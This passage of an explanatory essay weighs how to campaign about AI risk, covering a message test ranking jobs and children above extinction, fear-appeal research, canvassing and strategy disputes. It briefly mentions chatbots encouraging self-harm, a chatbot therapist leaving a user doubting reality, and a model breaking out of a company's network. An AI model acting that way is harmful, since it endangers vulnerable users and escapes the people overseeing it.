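3. Each time, people picked the most and the least compelling message, thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative.
4. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each message and averaged the scores by theme.

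| Theme, from best to worst where the order is clear | How it did |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | High, with the least variation between its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, with more appeal to Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality, mental health | People more often picked these as the least compelling |
| Extinction | Lowest average score |

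Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A message that appeared 100 times and was picked as best 40 times and as worst 15 times would score 0.25. Forced choices avoid the common problem of people rating nearly everything as important. In Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, 403 Americans rated 16 worries about AI in the same month, and the average was above "somewhat concerned" for every worry except the suffering of AI systems.

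But the scores are only relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores of the 18 messages have to balance out around zero. A message could score below zero even if it would lead people to write to Congress, or come top even if it wouldn't. Small differences can also look large. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 11. If most people can sense that the first is slightly stronger, it will win most of the comparisons between them.

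The test also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, since nobody gave their views before and after. A person might pick a message because they already agree with it. AI Impacts found that people's ratings of its arguments for extinction risk had little to do with whether the arguments changed their estimates, and the same could easily be true here.

The test also relied on people to predict what would make them act. Such predictions are informative but overstate how much people will do. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments in 2006 and found that when a treatment changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations, it changed their behaviour by 0.36. In a more closely related experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a gloomy statement about AI and jobs made people keener on government action but no more willing to sign a petition. Similarly,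 Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down a theme's average. A message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real did so poorly that mental health would have averaged about zero without it. The Seismic test also covered only six themes, so a theme it left out might do better than any of them. The top three worries in Travis M. were misinformation, scams and the use of AI by authoritarian governments, with jobs fourth, and none of those top three was a theme in the Seismic test.

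Trippenbach and colleagues want a public movement and recommend a way to start one, which gives them a reason to prefer a clear result. In their summary, extinction ranks last in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranks last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. But they also believe extinction is a danger, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank last. The overall order is probably right for these 18 messages.

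They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Search data at least show what people did rather than what they said they would do. But searches follow the news, and looking up a regulation takes much less commitment than campaigning for it.

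### Death, doubling and distance

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* gives three psychological reasons why talk of extinction works poorly. All three come from research on other subjects, and its writers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. This draws on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. The Many Labs 4 project repeated that experiment at 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and reported in 2022 that it did not find the effect, with or without advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had departed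 from its own plan by including laboratories with too few participants. A reanalysis that selected the data in many different ways still found evidence against the effect. Two Norwegian psychologists, Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad, also failed to find it in their experiments.

These failures remove much of the support for the claim that a reminder of death reliably makes people defend what they already believe. The Seismic results also fit that claim poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, and people in the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, which was part of why the children theme was so powerful.

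The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which something keeps multiplying by the same factor. The evidence for this is much better. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly figures for an index of pollution, which rose from 3 to 148, and asked them to continue the series another five years. Most gave a figure less than a tenth of what the same rate of growth would produce. Someone who makes this mistake about AI will think there is plenty of time.

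Yet the mistake should weaken a warning about jobs just as much, because a forecast that AI will soon do most office work also depends on fast improvement. The jobs warning still came top. The mistake can also be corrected. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans thought the coronavirus spread linearly, and that teaching them to avoid this error increased their support for social distancing. If poor intuition about growth is the obstacle, campaigners could explain the growth instead of switching to another topic.

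The third reason is that the danger is remote from anyone's experience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* relies on the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they have related it to themselves. This effect concerns memory, and people can remember a message without acting on it. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's experiment on university exams supports part of the link between the two, since students examined an argument more closely when the exam would affect them.

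Other evidence suggests that people don't have to be affected themselves for a message to move them. Before participants in Travis M. read about any particular danger, 43% were more concerned about AI's effect on society than its effect on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. In the Seismic test, people without children ranked the children theme second, while mental health, a very personal subject, did badly.

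Messages about extinction may have done badly simply because people think extinction is less likely. About seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and many have read about a child harmed by a chatbot, but only about a quarter of voters think extinction is likely. A person choosing between "AI will take jobs" and "AI could kill everyone" may pick the one they believe. If so, a one-line message about extinction lacks the reasons people need to believe it, and a fair test would compare it with a longer message that gives those reasons. The results for weapons of mass destruction also fit this explanation, because people know such weapons exist.

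### Fear with something to do

Research on health campaigns suggests that frightening messages tend to persuade people rather than make them turn away. Fear appeals try to change behaviour by describing a danger, such as what smoking does to the lungs. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 27,372 people. Compared with people who saw a milder message or none, those who saw a fear appeal changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 61st percentile. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

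The messages worked better when they described the danger as severe and the audience as likely to suffer from it, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about extinction. They also worked better when they described something effective people could do about the danger. An influential theory by the communication researcher Kim Witte predicts that frightened people who see no way out will try to control their fear instead of the danger, for example by deciding that the warning is nonsense. The meta-analysis only partly supports this theory, because messages that didn't mention any effective action still had some effect.

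A warning may need to come with specific instructions before people act on it. In 1965, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, which persuaded many of them that they should have an injection. About 3% of those who read only the leaflet went to get one, compared with about 28% of those who also received a map of the health centre and a suggestion to plan when they would go. The map and plan had little effect on students who had read no warning.

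Most fear appeals in this research concern health, where a person can remove much of the danger by getting an injection or quitting smoking. No individual can do that for extinction by AI. Writing to a senator is easy, but it reduces the danger by an amount too small to notice. This may help explain the quarter of voters who think extinction likely but give AI no priority, as they may have concluded that worrying would achieve nothing. Some may have only guessed at the likelihood when the pollster called. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals were better at prompting a single action than a repeated one, so asking for a vote on a named bill is more promising than asking for years of activism.

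We can't tell from the Seismic test how much of this applies to AI. A message that stated the danger of extinction, named a bill that would reduce it and gave the date of the vote might do considerably better than one that only stated the danger. But it would need a premise connecting the bill to the danger, so it would have to include some argument.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

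Other critics of extinction warnings argue that they work too well, drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

In one experiment, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain each saw news headlines on one of three topics: AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about present harms. Every group worried much more about present harms than about extinction, which matches the order of themes in the Seismic test.

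This is strong evidence that reading about one danger does not make people stop caring about another. Concern does not seem to be limited in the way attention is, since a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days. When critics such as Paris Marx complain of distraction, they often mean the attention of journalists and governments, which an experiment on readers can't measure. Salience is also limited, because an issue can only rise in a ranking if another falls.

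Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction did not reduce concern about present harms, which suggests that campaigners can mention extinction without weakening a message about jobs or children. But headlines are short, and a speaker who moves from children's schoolwork to human extinction might still lose the audience's trust.

### Conversations in Manhattan

Some people who have talked to voters about AI in person find them more open to the subject than the Seismic test would suggest. In the spring of 2026, one volunteer canvassed New York's 12th congressional district for Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running in the Democratic primary. In about 160 hours of earlier canvassing, the volunteer had mostly tried to connect a candidate to whatever the voter cared about. This time the volunteer raised AI first, and about nine in ten voters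 stayed for the whole conversation.

People accepted, for example, that humans could lose control of AI, that its makers don't know how it works and that the companies are moving too fast. The volunteer had expected them to reply instead that AI was a word predictor or a financial bubble. The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. A conversation qualified as persuasive if the voter took a leaflet or gave a name and postcode, and if the volunteer thought the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores.

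This is an anecdote from someone who wanted it to be true. The district is wealthy and highly educated, and people who hate the subject don't stop to talk. The volunteer's guess about votes is the weakest part of the account. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on how Americans vote in general elections. Such contact can persuade people in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, so the volunteer was at least working in a favourable setting.

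It is also unclear what the voters were agreeing to. "We could lose control of AI" might mean that a machine resists its makers, but to many people it means that employers and a few large companies will use AI on them without asking. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at the event Mills described that voters felt the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI did. Focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also described AI as part of a wider loss of control over people's lives.

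The same ambiguity affects polls. According to Labow, about eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. That could include people who want laws against algorithms that fire workers and people who want a way to shut down a rogue superintelligence. A campaigner can bring both groups to the same rally without explaining what human control means, but their differences will emerge when someone has to write the bill.

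### Start with children, or go big?

People who fear extinction disagree about whether to lead with it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues for starting with familiar harms, and its case has four premises:

1. Legislators act against a powerful industry only when voters give an issue priority.
2. Messages about jobs and children can raise AI's priority, and messages about extinction can't.
3. Laws against familiar harms can require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.
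4. Once those rules and the people who enforce them exist, governments can use them against catastrophic risks as well.

The paper uses environmental policy as its model, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting cause. It presents this as a way of thinking about the problem, not a prediction.

The second premise is stronger than a test of relative preference can support. The third is true of what such laws *can* do, but a government could also respond to a teenager's suicide by setting an age limit for chatbots and declaring the problem solved. Trippenbach and colleagues warn of this, and say that campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as a sign that AI needs broader regulation.

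The fourth premise has some merit. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not show whether a model could break out of a company's network. But an agency with the power to demand one test could later demand the other, and building an agency takes years. Liability carries over less well, because the threat of paying damages does little to deter a company if the accident would leave nobody to sue. Persily thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk.

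Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, argued the opposite at the same event. He understood the idea of starting with children but thought there was too little time, and said "we need to go big". He wants product-liability rules and a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before companies release them. Supporters of this approach can cite Quinnipiac's September poll, which showed that the public already backs such measures. But voters who support a policy do not necessarily punish politicians who ignore it, and AI's place in the November polls suggests that few would have.

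Jobs are a less convenient starting point than children. Fear of job loss leads most naturally to retraining, income support and rules on layoffs, none of which would make a dangerous system safer. Mamo admitted that his side didn't yet have a strong set of answers even to the jobs problem. Protecting jobs could also conflict with preventing dangerous AI. Building data centres has become one of the largest investment booms in American history, so stopping AI development abruptly might cause a recession and threaten the jobs that workers had joined the campaign to save.

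Opposition to data centres has a similar weakness. A local ban might slow AI development slightly, or the company might build in the next county. Neither outcome changes how the company tests its models.

Campaigners who lead with children while privately worrying about extinction also risk losing the public's trust. An opponent who finds out can call the concern for children a pretext, and most of the public already suspects the motives of people who talk about AI. Stating both worries openly would avoid this, and experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that raising extinction need not reduce concern about familiar harms. The sequence that worked best in Engagious's focus groups included both kinds of worry, moving from jobs and children to future catastrophes.

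Campaigners still have to connect the parts of that sequence. A parent who signed a petition to keep chatbots away from children has what she wanted once an age limit becomes law. To keep her support, campaigners would have to give her a reason to think a company that cannot stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm may also be unable to control a far more capable system.
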